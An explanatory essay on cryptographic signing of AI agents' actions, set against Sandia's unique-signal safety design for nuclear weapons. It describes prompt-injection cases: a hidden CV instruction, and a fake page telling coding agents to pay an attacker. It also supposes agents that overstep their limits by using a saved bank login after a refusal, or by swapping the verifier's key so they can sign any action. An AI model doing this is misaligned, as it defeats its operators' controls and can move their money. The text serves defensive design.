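# Cryptographic authorization of AI-initiated actions: what signing prevents and where trust moves

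## Signatures, tokens and the path from an agent's request to its effect

Under cryptographic authorization, a computer system carries out an action only when the request comes with a valid digital signature or a token (a piece of data, usually signed) that grants permission for it. Banks and software publishers have long relied on such checks. Developers now use them to check requests from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools as well as producing text. For example, a signature check is one way to stop an agent from paying the wrong bill.

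The signature check may achieve less than it appears to. Nuclear weapon designers apply a strict standard called incompatibility, which requires that nothing in the system can produce the enabling signal (the "unique signal") without deliberate human action. A signature requirement might meet that standard for an AI agent, or it might only move trust from the agent to whoever holds the keys and whatever decides when to use them. Determining which requires some knowledge of how the signing system works.

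### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the runtime, treats some of that text as commands. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on an authorization system for agents, describes the usual path: a user sends a message to the runtime, which forwards the conversation to the model; the model emits a tool call; and the runtime executes the call against files, web services or other resources. A tool call is a structured request that names a function and supplies its parameters, such as "pay" with a payee, an amount and a currency.

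*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation broadly, as any request, passed through a model, that makes a system outside the model read, write, compute or transmit something. Looking up an invoice counts, as does paying it. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to tools. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories for the protocol between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing share of those tools act on the world.

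The text that an agent reads can change what it requests. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that a model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them. In his example, a candidate hides a line in a CV instructing a recruiting system's model to approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply. This is prompt injection. He doubts that it will ever be fully prevented, and prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" (a confused deputy is a program that one party tricks into misusing authority granted by another). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about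 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including models from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. Every model was vulnerable, with between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeding, depending on the model. The organisers call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and real attackers usually cannot. However, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so persistence helped. Agents that can spend money have also faced prompt injection outside competitions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security firm Zscaler found a fake documentation page with hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a 3 dollar licence key by paying an attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested 26 models on similar fraudulent sites, and four made the payment.

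Surapani and colleagues conclude that a tool call should be treated as a proposal from the model. The rest of the system then has to establish whose authority applies, decide whether the action is allowed, and enforce the decision. Signatures are used at this stage.

### Keys, signatures, hashes and certificates

A digital signature scheme consists of three operations. Key generation produces a linked pair of values: a signing key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Signing takes the signing key and a message and returns a short string, the signature. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns yes or no. In symbols, with *sk* for the signing key, *pk* for the public key and *m* for the message:

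- KeyGen() → (*sk*, *pk*)
- Sign(*sk*, *m*) → *s*
- Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) → yes or no

A signature that the owner made on *m* passes verification, but it fails if anyone later changes even one digit of *m*. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says its approved algorithms aim to prevent an adversary who does not know the signing key from producing a valid signature on a different message. Cryptographers formally define this property as unforgeability. It depends on the key staying secret. The owner may generate the key pair or get it from somebody else, but NIST points out that an owner who gets it from somebody else has to trust the supplier not to sign in the owner's name.

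Messages can be long, so for efficiency most of the approved schemes first hash the message and then sign the hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, so a 40-page contract and a one-line payment order produce strings of the same length. NIST requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a chosen hash, or find two different inputs with the same hash. A person or device shown only the hash cannot see a payment's payee or amount.

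Verifying a signature establishes whether the holder of the signing key that matches a given public key signed the message, but not who that holder is. NIST gives the example of a stranger who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims that the President of the United States signed it. The signature verifies even though the claim is false. The usual remedy is a certificate, a statement that a given public key belongs to a given owner, which a certification authority signs with its own key. The verifier of a payment order may therefore check two signatures, one on the order and one on the certificate, and it relies on the authority to have checked the owner's identity properly.

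### Bearer tokens and tokens bound to a holder

Agents seldom sign every request themselves and more often present a token that another system issued. Much of the web does this with OAuth, a standard in which a program (the client) gets an access token from an authorization server and presents it to a resource server, which holds the data or controls the action.

The ordinary kind of token is a bearer token, which anyone who has it can use. A static API key, the long password that many online services give developers, works the same way. Surapani and colleagues note that the service receiving the credential cannot distinguish a call by the intended agent from one made by a compromised runtime or triggered by an injected instruction.

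A bound token is useless without a particular signing key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues specify one widely applicable form in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The client generates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. The client then sends each request with a fresh signed proof that contains the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. A thief who copies only the token cannot make the proof, so the resource server refuses the thief's request.

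That is a real gain against theft, but the proof covers only the method and address of the request, not the body, where a payment request would normally carry its amount. A proof made for a 10,000 dollar payment would also match a 100,000 dollar payment to the same address. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to protect the body in transit. They also note that the mechanism cannot stop malicious code running inside the client, which can use the signing key without stealing it. An agent acting on a planted instruction is in much the same position, since it rightfully holds the key and its proofs are genuine.

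### Signing code and signing an action

NIST lists both software distribution and electronic funds transfer as uses of digital signatures. The two can use the same algorithm, but a signature means something different in each.

When a publisher signs a program, it hashes the finished file and signs the hash. Before installing the program, a computer recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. If the signature is valid, the holder of the publisher's key released this file and nobody has altered it since. The check doesn't show what the program will do or limit how often anyone runs it, and the same signature is valid for every copy.

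A signed action is a message that describes one effect, such as a payment of a stated sum to a stated account. It normally includes an expiry time and a one-time number that prevents reuse. The signature works as permission because the operator of the receiving system has configured that system to allow the effect only with that evidence. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a design of this kind, in which the model never receives credentials for the payment service or the database and can only emit proposals. The program that executes them requires a signed token containing a hash of the action, the version of the policy that applied and an expiry time. If the relevant facts have changed since the approval, the token no longer works for the original action.

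Some signatures on agents' requests, like code signatures, show where a request came from rather than whether it was permitted. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes tool-call signing, in which the company that hosts a model signs each call. A verifier can then confirm which model issued the call, for which tool and with which arguments, and that nobody tampered with it on the way. The signature would still be valid if a planted sentence in an email had led the model to request a payment.

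Gabbay (2026) argues in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* that a signature certifies that the sender knew a certain key, but cannot prove in advance that an action is correct or complies with a policy. Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, extends this to delegated authority, arguing that knowing who an agent is and that somebody gave it a credential does not establish that a particular request meets the policy in force. Both propose that the request carry a mathematical proof that it satisfies a written policy. Gabbay concedes that the proof could not show that the policy itself is the right one.

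A common middle case is a signed permission that covers a range of future actions. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) proposes an "agent passport", a signed credential that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. His example allows payments of up to 5,000 US dollars per transaction and 25,000 per day. These limits would block a single request for 10,000 dollars but allow two requests for 5,000, which the issuer may not have intended.

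The two uses of signing overlap in a software release. If an agent asks for a signature on a new version of a program, it receives an ordinary code signature. Computers that update themselves will rely on that signature to install the file, so signing is already the consequential act.

### Five roles and a 10,000 dollar invoice

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its suppliers' bills, and a $10,000 invoice arrives by email. Five roles lie between the agent's request and the payment.

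1. The requester asks for the effect. Here that is the agent, which reads the email, matches the invoice to a purchase order and emits a tool call to pay 10,000 dollars to the supplier's account. So far a program has produced some text and no money has moved.
2. The authorizer decides whether the request should go ahead. A person, a rule set or another program can fill this role. In this company a finance manager sees the payee, the amount and the invoice number on a screen, and approves.
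3. The signing service holds the signing key. After the approval it assembles a message from the payee, amount, currency and invoice number, adds an expiry time and a one-time number, and signs the result. The agent has no access to the key.
4. The verifier stands in front of the payment system and needs only the public key. It checks the signature against the payment it is about to release, confirms that the approval has not expired, and looks up whether the one-time number has appeared before. If any check fails, the payment stops there.
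5. The resource is the thing that changes, in this case the company's bank account. Its balance falls by 10,000 dollars, and that transfer is the effect.

Surapani and colleagues use the terms of access control, in which the authorizer corresponds to a policy decision point and the verifier to a policy enforcement point. Engineers separate the two because a correct decision has no effect if the component that releases the money never checks it.

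One machine may do several of these jobs. The middleware in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) intercepts an agent's tool call, matches it against the rules for the task, runs the tool itself and then signs the result, so that servers later in the chain can check where a value came from. The rule match authorizes the call, and the signature, which comes after the effect, records what happened. By default, the gateway in *aiAuthZ* only returns a verdict of allow or deny before the call runs, and leaves execution to others. A runtime with its own bank credentials could therefore ignore a denial. With an optional component switched on, the gateway also forwards permitted calls, and fetches the credentials only after it has authorized the call. This makes the gateway harder to bypass but also a more attractive target for attackers.

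A small company might put the whole path on one server, including the agent, a file of spending rules, the signing key and the code that sends payments to the bank. Every payment would carry a valid signature, but anyone who took over the server could sign whatever they liked.

Putting the roles on separate machines means that an agent without the key can no longer write its own approval. However, a verifier that accepts only signed requests still depends on other parts of the system. Uchibeke, whose employer develops the passport system, says it assumes that the runtime calls the authorization check before each tool runs, that the policy engine evaluates the rules as written, and that nobody has compromised the signing key. In the invoice example, the manager must also read the screen, the screen must show the right account, and the signing service must sign what the manager saw.

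## What incompatibility means in nuclear weapon safety

Engineers designing safety devices for US nuclear weapons needed a gate that would open on a deliberate command and otherwise stay shut, but they could not vouch for the equipment carrying the command. Sandia National Laboratories, which develops the weapons' non-nuclear parts, began working on the problem in the early 1970s. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) describes the solution, and an appendix covers designs that fell short of it.

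### Why engineers could not rely on the wiring

A weapon's firing system needs electrical energy. A safety device called a strong link blocks that energy until it receives an enabling signal, and engineers design it to behave predictably in a crash or fire. If the enabling signal were a plain voltage on a wire, a live cable could touch that wire in a crash, and the strong link would respond as it would to a command. Better insulation would only partly help. Spray and Cooper consider it impractical to isolate the wire from every electrical source in an accident.

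Engineers could instead try to work out how all the equipment behaves when it burns or breaks. They would have to analyze and test every component that might matter, and do it again after each modification. Spray and Cooper think this would be prohibitively expensive, and call the behavior "unknown and unknowable".

They also warn that a damaged system's response can be unknowable without being random. Designers choose which wires run side by side in a cable, what the parts are made of, how the circuit boards are laid out and how the software works. These choices make a damaged system more likely to respond in certain ways. An analyst who treats an accident as a series of coin flips can calculate a very small probability that has little to do with the real accident.

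*Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* (Cooper, 2002) traces the safety requirement to a 1968 letter, known by the name of the defense official Carl Walske, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance of premature nuclear detonation per accident. Sandia decided that no single safety device could achieve that, so it split the job between two subsystems and aimed for a failure probability well below 10⁻³ in each. The two probabilities can be multiplied to reach 10⁻⁶ only if the subsystems fail independently, so each has its own strong link and its own signal, unrelated to the other's.

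One early proposal was to find an electrical waveform that no device associated with nuclear weapons had ever used, and publish it with a warning against using it. Spray and Cooper call this the "forbidden format" and give two reasons it failed. Engineers would have had to prove that nothing in the weapon system could produce the waveform in an accident, which was the analysis they were trying to avoid. They also couldn't find a pattern that no future designer would want.

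### A sequence of 24 events

Sandia's eventual solution was the unique signal, a sequence of usually 24 events, each of type A or B. The events arrive at the strong link one at a time. A correct event moves its mechanism forward one position, and a wrong event locks it in a safe condition. In a typical design, steel teeth inside the strong link encode the correct order. Spray and Cooper compare the process to a maze in which nobody can walk backward, so one wrong turn ends the attempt.

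A and B are ordinary signals. An A could be a short electrical pulse and a B a long one, or they could be two different digital messages, or a push and a pull on a stiff cable. An accident can easily produce either, and the design is not meant to prevent that. Spray and Cooper imagine an accident that connects a radio operator's voice circuit to the strong link's input. The strong link would respond only to how long the operator held the microphone switch down, so "Yes!" and "No!" could both register as the same short pulse.

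The signal's order makes it incompatible with anything the rest of the system is likely to produce by accident. Incompatibility complements isolation, which means physically keeping a dangerous thing away from where it could do harm. The strong link isolates energy from the parts that could cause a detonation. Its own input wires can't be isolated from stray electricity, so they have to carry a signal that stray electricity is unlikely to produce.

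### Choosing the order

Spray and Cooper evaluate an order by calculating how likely an accident would be to produce it if the accident had the worst possible tendencies. The simplest case is an accident that produces events independently, with probability *p* of an A each time. A pattern with *a* As and *b* Bs then has probability:

*p*^*a* × (1 − *p*)^*b*

A pattern of 23 As followed by one B is a bad choice. If A and B are equally likely, the probability of producing it by chance is (1/2)²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. But if a fault raises *p*, the probability of an A, to 23/24, the pattern's probability rises to about 1 in 64. Nobody can rule that fault out, so the pattern should be judged by the higher probability. For a pattern with twelve As and twelve Bs, the worst case is *p* = 1/2, which gives about 1 in 17 million, because any bias toward A or B makes the correct pattern less likely.

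Equal numbers are not enough. The pattern ABABAB... also has twelve of each, and a live wire swinging between two contacts could produce it. The analysis therefore also counts pairs. Let *AB* be the number of times that a B follows an A in the pattern, and define *AA*, *BA* and *BB* in the same way. If each event in an accident depends at most on the one before it, the highest probability of producing the pattern is:

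*P* = (*AA*/(*AA*+*AB*))^*AA* × (*AB*/(*AA*+*AB*))^*AB* × (*BA*/(*BA*+*BB*))^*BA* × (*BB*/(*BA*+*BB*))^*BB*

Here 0⁰ counts as 1. In the alternating pattern, a B follows every A and an A follows every B except the last, so the formula gives *P* = 1. One of Spray and Cooper's good examples has 6 *AA*, 6 *AB*, 5 *BA* and 6 *BB* pairs, for which *P* is about 1 in 8 million.

The calculated figure of 1 in 8 million isn't the actual probability of an accidental signal. The pattern ABBAABBA... has balanced events and balanced pairs, but it is a simple repetition that a malfunctioning machine might produce. Spray and Cooper therefore add rules from engineering experience, such as allowing no more than four events of one type in a row and excluding periodic or symmetrical patterns. They chose 24 events partly by judgment, leaving room for the pattern to be 100 to 1,000 times weaker than calculated.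 A thousandfold loss would turn 1 in 8 million into 1 in 8,000, which is still within the 10⁻³ target.

The calculation also assumes a single attempt, which is why the strong link locks after a wrong event. Some delivery systems had to be able to reverse a commitment, so Sandia also built strong links that could reset and try again. For these, the engineers assumed that an electrical fault might operate the switch at full speed for 30 days. If each try took one second (a figure chosen here for illustration), there would be about 2.6 million tries in that time, and the pattern would need about 22 more events to compensate. The MC2969, which Cooper identifies as the first strong link, was resettable and used 47 events.

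### Three conditions on the channel

Between the source, where the signal enters, and the strong link is the communication channel. It can be a copper wire or a series of aircraft computers. The calculations above work only if an accident in this channel has to produce the events one by one. Spray and Cooper set three conditions to make sure of that:

1. The channel must carry each event individually.
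2. The channel must contain no pre-stored knowledge of the correct pattern.
3. The channel must process every event in the same way.

A single wire meets the requirement for individual events because two pulses physically cannot travel on it at once or change places. Digital equipment doesn't ensure this, since one message could easily hold all 24 events, and an engineer who cares about efficiency will be tempted to send them that way. A single fault could then deliver the whole signal, such as by fetching the wrong item from memory or accepting a message meant for another device. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission* (1988) models mathematically how dependence between events raises the chance of accidental generation, and also recommends communicating each event separately. Sending 24 short messages uses little of a modern data link's capacity.

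Pre-storage is the presence of the pattern, or the means to produce it, inside the system before anyone intends to use it. A stored copy can become the source of an accidental signal. Partial information about the pattern is also dangerous, because a component could use it to block sequences that don't resemble the correct one, including the wrong events that would have locked the strong link.

Spray and Cooper suggest testing for pre-storage by asking what would have to change if the strong link used a different pattern. Any point in the channel that would have to change contains information about the current pattern. By this test, a server that keeps a signing key ready for use has pre-storage, since a new key would mean changing the server.

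The requirement for equal treatment rules out a subtler kind of stored knowledge. The channel can safely repair garbled events before passing them on if it applies the same rule to every event. But a rule that depends on position might "correct" a garbled first event into the right first event and a garbled second event into the right second event, until it has turned electrical noise into the enabling signal. For the same reason, the channel may not count events. To tell a repeated message from a new one, it can use a single bit that flips with each new event.

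If the channel meets all three conditions, nobody has to design, analyze or test it for accidents. Only the source and the strong link need to behave predictably in a crash or a fire. The computers in between can fail in unforeseen ways and the safety argument still holds, because they never hold more than one event at a time.

### Keeping the pattern outside the system

If the operator's console stored the correct pattern, a damaged console could send it. Spray and Cooper apply isolation to information by keeping the pattern in a separate component that a person must physically insert, such as a memory key, tape cassette, smart card or printed bar code. The reader in the console only translates the events one by one and can't produce the pattern without the component.

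They treat the subsystem as losing its protection against accidents as soon as the component is inserted. The equipment beyond the reader may be ordinary hardware and can't be relied on to block the signal. They reject using software to detect a mistaken insertion and block the signal, because the same accident could disable the software. The safeguards therefore have to work before insertion. The component must be visibly separate from the console and have features, such as a seal wire, that show whether anyone has tampered with it.

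Testing and training raise a similar problem. If crews practiced with the real signal, some device in a complicated aircraft might capture it and still have it when a live weapon was connected. Crews should instead practice with a deliberately poor pattern, ABBABBABB..., which no strong link uses.

Status displays can also introduce pre-storage. Some weapons hold the incoming events in a memory and pass them to the strong link only after release from the aircraft, so that the operator can still cancel. The operator wants to know whether the memory holds the enabling pattern, and the obvious way to check is to compare its contents with a stored copy of the pattern. Some designs stored a one-way transform of the pattern instead, similar in purpose to a hash. Spray and Cooper object to this too, because engineers would have to prove that no accident could reverse the transform, and the check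 might still allow several tries at the right pattern. They prefer to put the comparison data in the separate component along with the pattern. Cooper, in *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals*, warns that a badly used verification scheme risks "a false sense of complacency".

Spray and Cooper distinguish subsystems driven by intent, where the operator's action enters the unique signal, from subsystems driven by trajectory, where a device in the weapon generates or releases the signal after sensing the conditions of flight. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, a weapon's sensors check conditions such as free-fall time, acceleration, temperature and pressure during delivery. A trajectory subsystem must still trace back to a human action, because somebody has to launch or release the weapon. But the safety argument also depends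 on the launch signal and the sensed conditions, both of which must meet strict requirements.

An intent subsystem does not depend on sensed conditions. According to Cooper, Sandia's goal by the early 1980s was to have a person initiate both signals, an arrangement called double intent, and the Pershing II missile had the first form of it. An AI system that holds its own signing key would be closer to the trajectory design, because the signal would come from a machine responding to what it senses.

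### The keyboard example

Spray and Cooper's most instructive cautionary example involves the 47-event pattern of the MC2969. Aircraft consoles already had keyboards, so using them as the source of the pattern avoided new hardware. But nobody wanted an operator to press a key 47 times, so the designers compressed the pattern.

The 47 events fall into eight alternating runs of As and Bs. The operator typed the length of each run as a hexadecimal digit (a digit with 16 possible values), and equipment further along expanded them into the 47 events. For example, typing 3 and then 2 would produce AAABB. The strong link received the same events as before, so in normal use nothing seemed to have changed.

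Spray and Cooper first compare the number of possible patterns:

- 47 separate events allow 2⁴⁷ = 140,737,488,355,328 patterns.
- Eight hexadecimal digits allow 16⁸ = 4,294,967,296 patterns.

The keyboard therefore has about 33,000 times fewer possible patterns than the 140 trillion at full length. Only about 2% of the digit patterns expand to exactly 47 events, so fewer than 100 million full-length patterns can get through.

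Wrong patterns lock the strong link, so losing them can make the system less safe. Suppose an accident tends to produce ABABAB..., which is quite plausible for a damaged circuit. That sequence would lock the strong link if it were sent directly, but the keyboard system can't send it, because 47 alternating events form 47 runs and the equipment allows only eight. Some sequences of the wrong length could also leave the strong link partway toward its enabled state without locking it.

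They then apply the pair formula to the keystrokes. The eight digits include seven different keys. One key appears twice, with a different key following it each time, which contributes two factors of 1/2. Every other key that has a successor always has the same one, and contributes a factor of 1. The result is:

*P* = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

For comparison, the same formula gives roughly 1 in 130 million for the 47 separate events. The 1/4 is the probability for an accident with the worst tendencies the model allows, not the share of all accidents that would enable the strong link. Spray and Cooper caution against reading such results as actual probabilities. Still, the calculation no longer provides useful assurance.

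The keyboard has nine other hexadecimal keys, and pressing any of them would be wrong, but Spray and Cooper argue that nothing guarantees an accident would produce those keystrokes. For the same reason, adding more keys doesn't help.

The expansion equipment also fails the test for pre-storage because it is built for eight alternating runs, and a pattern with ten would require a different design. It was often located near the weapon, so the compressed signal traveled through most of the channel. Engineers would then have had to analyze all the equipment along the way for accidents, which the unique signal was supposed to make unnecessary. Compression saved the operator 39 keystrokes, but designers could no longer assume that an accident must produce each event separately.

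A keyboard could satisfy the conditions if it had only two keys, A and B, and the operator pressed one for every event. Spray and Cooper reject this as impractical for people to do reliably and recommend the separate component instead. In his later report, Cooper lists the eight-keystroke design under the heading "Masking Risk through Complexity".

The risk that such shortcuts add is hard to estimate. Sandia National Laboratories' *Unique Signal mathematical analysis task group FY03 status report* (2003) describes the standard approach as "mathematically assured", but acknowledges many unsolved mathematical problems in assessing departures from it. That assurance therefore applies only to systems that follow all the rules.

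### Accidents, adversaries and permissive action links

This protection doesn't depend on secrecy. The pattern is usually fixed and unclassified, and Spray and Cooper print the MC2969's in full. Publishing the pattern doesn't make a burning cable more likely to produce it, but the unique signal is not designed to stop a person who knows the pattern and deliberately sends it. The features that guard against mistaken insertion at the operator's console have the same limit. Spray and Cooper describe the tamper indicators there as a safety function, not a security function, aimed at the "friendly fiddler" rather than a determined adversary.

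They also state that encryption does not improve safety in accidents. Encryption can hide a message from an eavesdropper, but if a fault releases a stored copy of the pattern before encryption, the channel will encrypt, deliver and decrypt it as usual. Where security requires an encrypted channel, each independently encrypted block should represent only one event, because one fault could otherwise produce several events together.

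Permissive action links are code locks that guard against unauthorized people by preventing the use of a weapon until someone enters the right code. Crawford (2023) explains that once weapons came as sealed units, designers could install security measures inside them. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists mechanical combination locks and, as category A, a four-digit electromechanical switch with ten positions per digit, most of which had been retired or replaced by 1987.

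A code lock protects against thieves and a unique signal protects against accidents, so comparing the 10,000 possible four-digit codes with the 16.8 million possible sequences of 24 two-way events is not very meaningful. The lock works only while the thief doesn't know the code. It could still work well against a thief if a computer stored the code and sent it in one message, but a fault in that computer might then send the code without anyone intending it. Publishing a unique signal's pattern doesn't make an accident more likely to produce it. A digital signature is more like the code lock, because its protection depends on keeping a key secret.

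## What a signature check guarantees

A digital signature protects against forgery, which cryptographers define using a game between an attacker and the holder of a signing key. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, presented a scheme that resists forgery even if the attacker can first get signatures on messages they choose. Cryptographers usually call this property existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack.

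### The forgery game

Brendel, Cremers and colleagues, in *The Provable Security of Ed25519*, set out the game before they analyze Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. It runs as follows:

1. Key generation produces a signing key *sk* and a public key *pk*. The attacker receives *pk*.
2. The attacker sends any message *m* to a signing oracle, a service that signs whatever it receives. The oracle returns a genuine signature and adds *m* to a list. The attacker may do this up to *Q* times, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures.
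3. The attacker outputs a message *m*′ and a signature *s*′.
4. The attacker wins if Verify(*pk*, *m*′, *s*′) returns yes and *m*′ is not on the list.

A scheme is secure for a time *t*, a number of requests *Q* and a probability *ε* if no attacker who runs for at most *t* and makes at most *Q* requests wins with probability above *ε*. "Existential" means that the attacker wins by forging a signature on any new message, even gibberish. A scheme that meets this definition therefore also protects the messages somebody would want to forge.

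The definition lets the attacker have any message signed. Few real signers will sign anything a stranger sends them, but attackers often have some influence over what a signer signs, so the definition covers the worst case. A message that the signer has already signed never counts as a forgery.

Suppose a sentence hidden in an email leads the company's agent to request a $10,000 payment to a fraudster's account, and the signing service signs the order. The order is now on the list of signed messages, so it doesn't count as a forgery under the security definition, even though the fraudster gets the money. A stronger algorithm wouldn't help, because the definition doesn't cover what a message means or why somebody signed it.

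Brendel and colleagues also describe a stricter property, strong unforgeability, under which even a new signature on an already signed message counts as a forgery. They use the attack on the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox to show what can happen without it. The recipient of a payment changed the signature to a different valid one before the transaction reached the blockchain, then claimed that the payment had failed. The sender looked for the original signature, didn't find it, and paid again. A payment gate can avoid this by checking for repeats using the one-time number inside the signed message, which the recipient can't alter, instead of the signature.

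### Comparison with the unique signal

A signature guards against an adversary who knows everything about the system except the signing key, unlike a unique signal, which guards against accidents and doesn't need to be secret.

A unique signal uses the same 24 events every time and means only "enable", so a recorded copy is dangerous. A signature covers one message, and a signed payment order with an expiry time and a one-time number works only once. A log of old approvals is therefore fairly harmless, but a stored copy of the signing key is dangerous.

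In theory, a signature is much stronger than a check for a specific pattern of 24 events with two possible outcomes each. A random sequence would match that pattern with probability 2⁻²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. Modern signature schemes aim for a 128-bit security level, at which the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. A computer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need roughly 11 trillion years to complete it.

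But these figures measure different things. The 2⁻²⁴ is the chance that a single undirected attempt succeeds, and the strong link locks after a wrong event. The 128-bit level describes the work needed to forge a signature deliberately, with unlimited attempts. The chance that random data passes the verifier is a closer match to Sandia's calculation. An Ed25519 signature has two halves, and for any given first half only about one value in 2²⁵² is right for the second, so a signature protects against electrical noise much better than a unique signal does.

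An accidental signature is unlikely to come from noise. A server that holds the key makes a valid signature whenever its signing code runs, so a faulty retry loop or a test script pointed at the live system could produce one that nobody intended. We can't bound the probability of that by counting bits. The keyboard that Spray and Cooper criticized had a similar problem because equipment along the way could turn a few keystrokes into many events.

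A key can also be easier to attack deliberately than its bit count implies if a computer generates it incorrectly. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered several signing keys of the certification authority eMudhra, including the numbers 4, 56 and 115. Eight bits allow 256 possibilities, 65,536 times fewer than a 24-event pattern allows. The holder of a certification authority's key can sign certificates in other people's names, so anyone who guessed one of these numbers could have impersonated many people.

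The checking devices differ too. A strong link is a mechanism that engineers can burn and crush to see how it behaves, while a verifier is software that parses a message, loads a public key, calls a cryptographic library and compares times. A mistake in any of these steps can let an unauthorized action through.

### Conditions for an incompatible gate

Working backward from an unintended payment gives six conditions that a signed gate must meet to achieve incompatibility:

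1. The mathematics is sound and the verifier applies it correctly. Otherwise the verifier may accept a signature that the key holder never made.
2. A verifier stands on every path to the effect. Otherwise money can move with no signature at all.
3. The signing key is beyond the requester's reach. An agent that can read or use the key can approve its own requests.
4. No service signs unapproved requests. An agent doesn't need the key if it can send an order to a signing service and get it back signed.
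5. The signed content fixes the effect. If an approval leaves out the payee, the approved sum can go to the wrong account.
6. The decision to sign does not rest on claims that the requester controls. A manager who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice may approve a payment that the invoice doesn't support.

A correct verifier on every path blocks actions until a valid signature arrives, just as a strong link blocks operation until it receives the enabling signal. The conditions on keys, signing services, content and decisions concern where valid signatures come from, and correspond to Sandia's ban on storing the enabling signal in advance. An agent that can get a signature by misleading the authorizer can produce the equivalent of that signal, even without access to the key.

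Even when all six conditions are met, a manager who sees accurate information can still approve a bad invoice. Incompatibility doesn't prevent bad decisions either, since a person who deliberately enters the unique signal enables the weapon whether or not doing so is wise.

### A verifier on every path

Computer security researchers have studied this requirement for decades. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks programs' attempts to use resources. He required that programs be unable to tamper with it, that it check every attempt, and that it be small enough to analyze and test thoroughly. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder used the name "complete mediation" for the principle that every access must be checked.

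In the invoice example, the payment system checks signatures on requests from the agent's runtime. The company may also have a web login for its bank saved in a browser that the agent can operate. A payroll program may have its own credentials, and somebody may have created an API key for testing and forgotten it. Any of these could move money without a signature, and the verifier's records would show nothing unusual.

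Gaps like these matter more with an agent than with a fixed program. A fixed program that gets a refusal usually stops or reports an error, whereas an agent may look for another tool that completes the task. For example, an agent told to get a bill paid may use the saved bank login, even if no one is attacking it.

The verifier is therefore safer next to the resource than next to the agent, where the runtime may be able to ignore a refusal. If the bank refused every unsigned transfer from the account, any other credentials the runtime held would be useless for payments. The company would then have to block payments through the bank's web login, or require a signature there too, which staff may find inconvenient.

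Complete mediation also fails if the verifier crashes and the payment queue carries on without it, because payments then go through unchecked. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers to be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permission may have changed since.

Tampering with the verifier is a more serious problem when agents write and deploy software. The verifier's public key isn't secret, but it must be the right one. An agent that can edit the verifier's configuration could generate a new key pair, install the new public key and produce valid signatures for any action. Keeping the original signing key in well-protected hardware wouldn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't need that key.

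### The Sigstore flaw

Software publishers use Sigstore to sign releases without having to guard a signing key for years. A flaw in Sigstore, published by its finders on December 3, 2026, shows how a verifier can accept a forgery even when no one has broken the mathematics.

According to Sigstore's documentation, the publisher's client software generates a key pair. It sends the public key to Fulcio, a certificate authority, along with a token from an identity provider that shows who the publisher is. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate linking that identity to the public key. The client then signs the release and deletes the private key.

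According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, the certificate lasts about ten minutes. People usually install the software much later, so verifiers need evidence that the signer signed it while the certificate was valid. A trusted timestamp or an entry in Rekor, a public log, can provide that evidence.

Ed25519, one of the signature schemes that Sigstore accepts, uses arithmetic on the points of a curve. Adding two points gives a third, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. One point, the identity *O*, works like zero, so every multiple of *O* is *O*. All signers use the same fixed starting point *B*. The signer has a secret number *a*, and the public key is the point *A* = *a*·*B*.

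To sign a message *m*, the signer derives a further secret number *r* from the key and the message, and then computes:

- *R* = *r*·*B*
- *h* = H(*R*, *A*, *m*), where H is a hash function
- *S* = *r* + *h*·*a*, with the result wrapping around at a fixed large number

The signature is the pair (*R*, *S*). The verifier recomputes *h* from the message in front of it and checks whether:

*S*·*B* = *R* + *h*·*A*

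A correctly generated signature passes because (*r* + *h*·*a*)·*B* equals *r*·*B* + *h*·(*a*·*B*), which is *R* + *h*·*A*. The message enters the check only through *h*. If somebody changes the message, *h* changes and the two sides no longer match.

Now suppose the public key *A* is the identity point *O*. Then *h*·*A* is *O* whatever the value of *h*, and the check becomes:

*S*·*B* = *R*

The check no longer depends on the message, so anyone can pick a number *S*, multiply *B* by it to get *R*, and have a signature that passes for every message, without knowing any secret. *Ed25519 Quirks*, an online note with the same derivation, points out that proper key generation never produces such a key.

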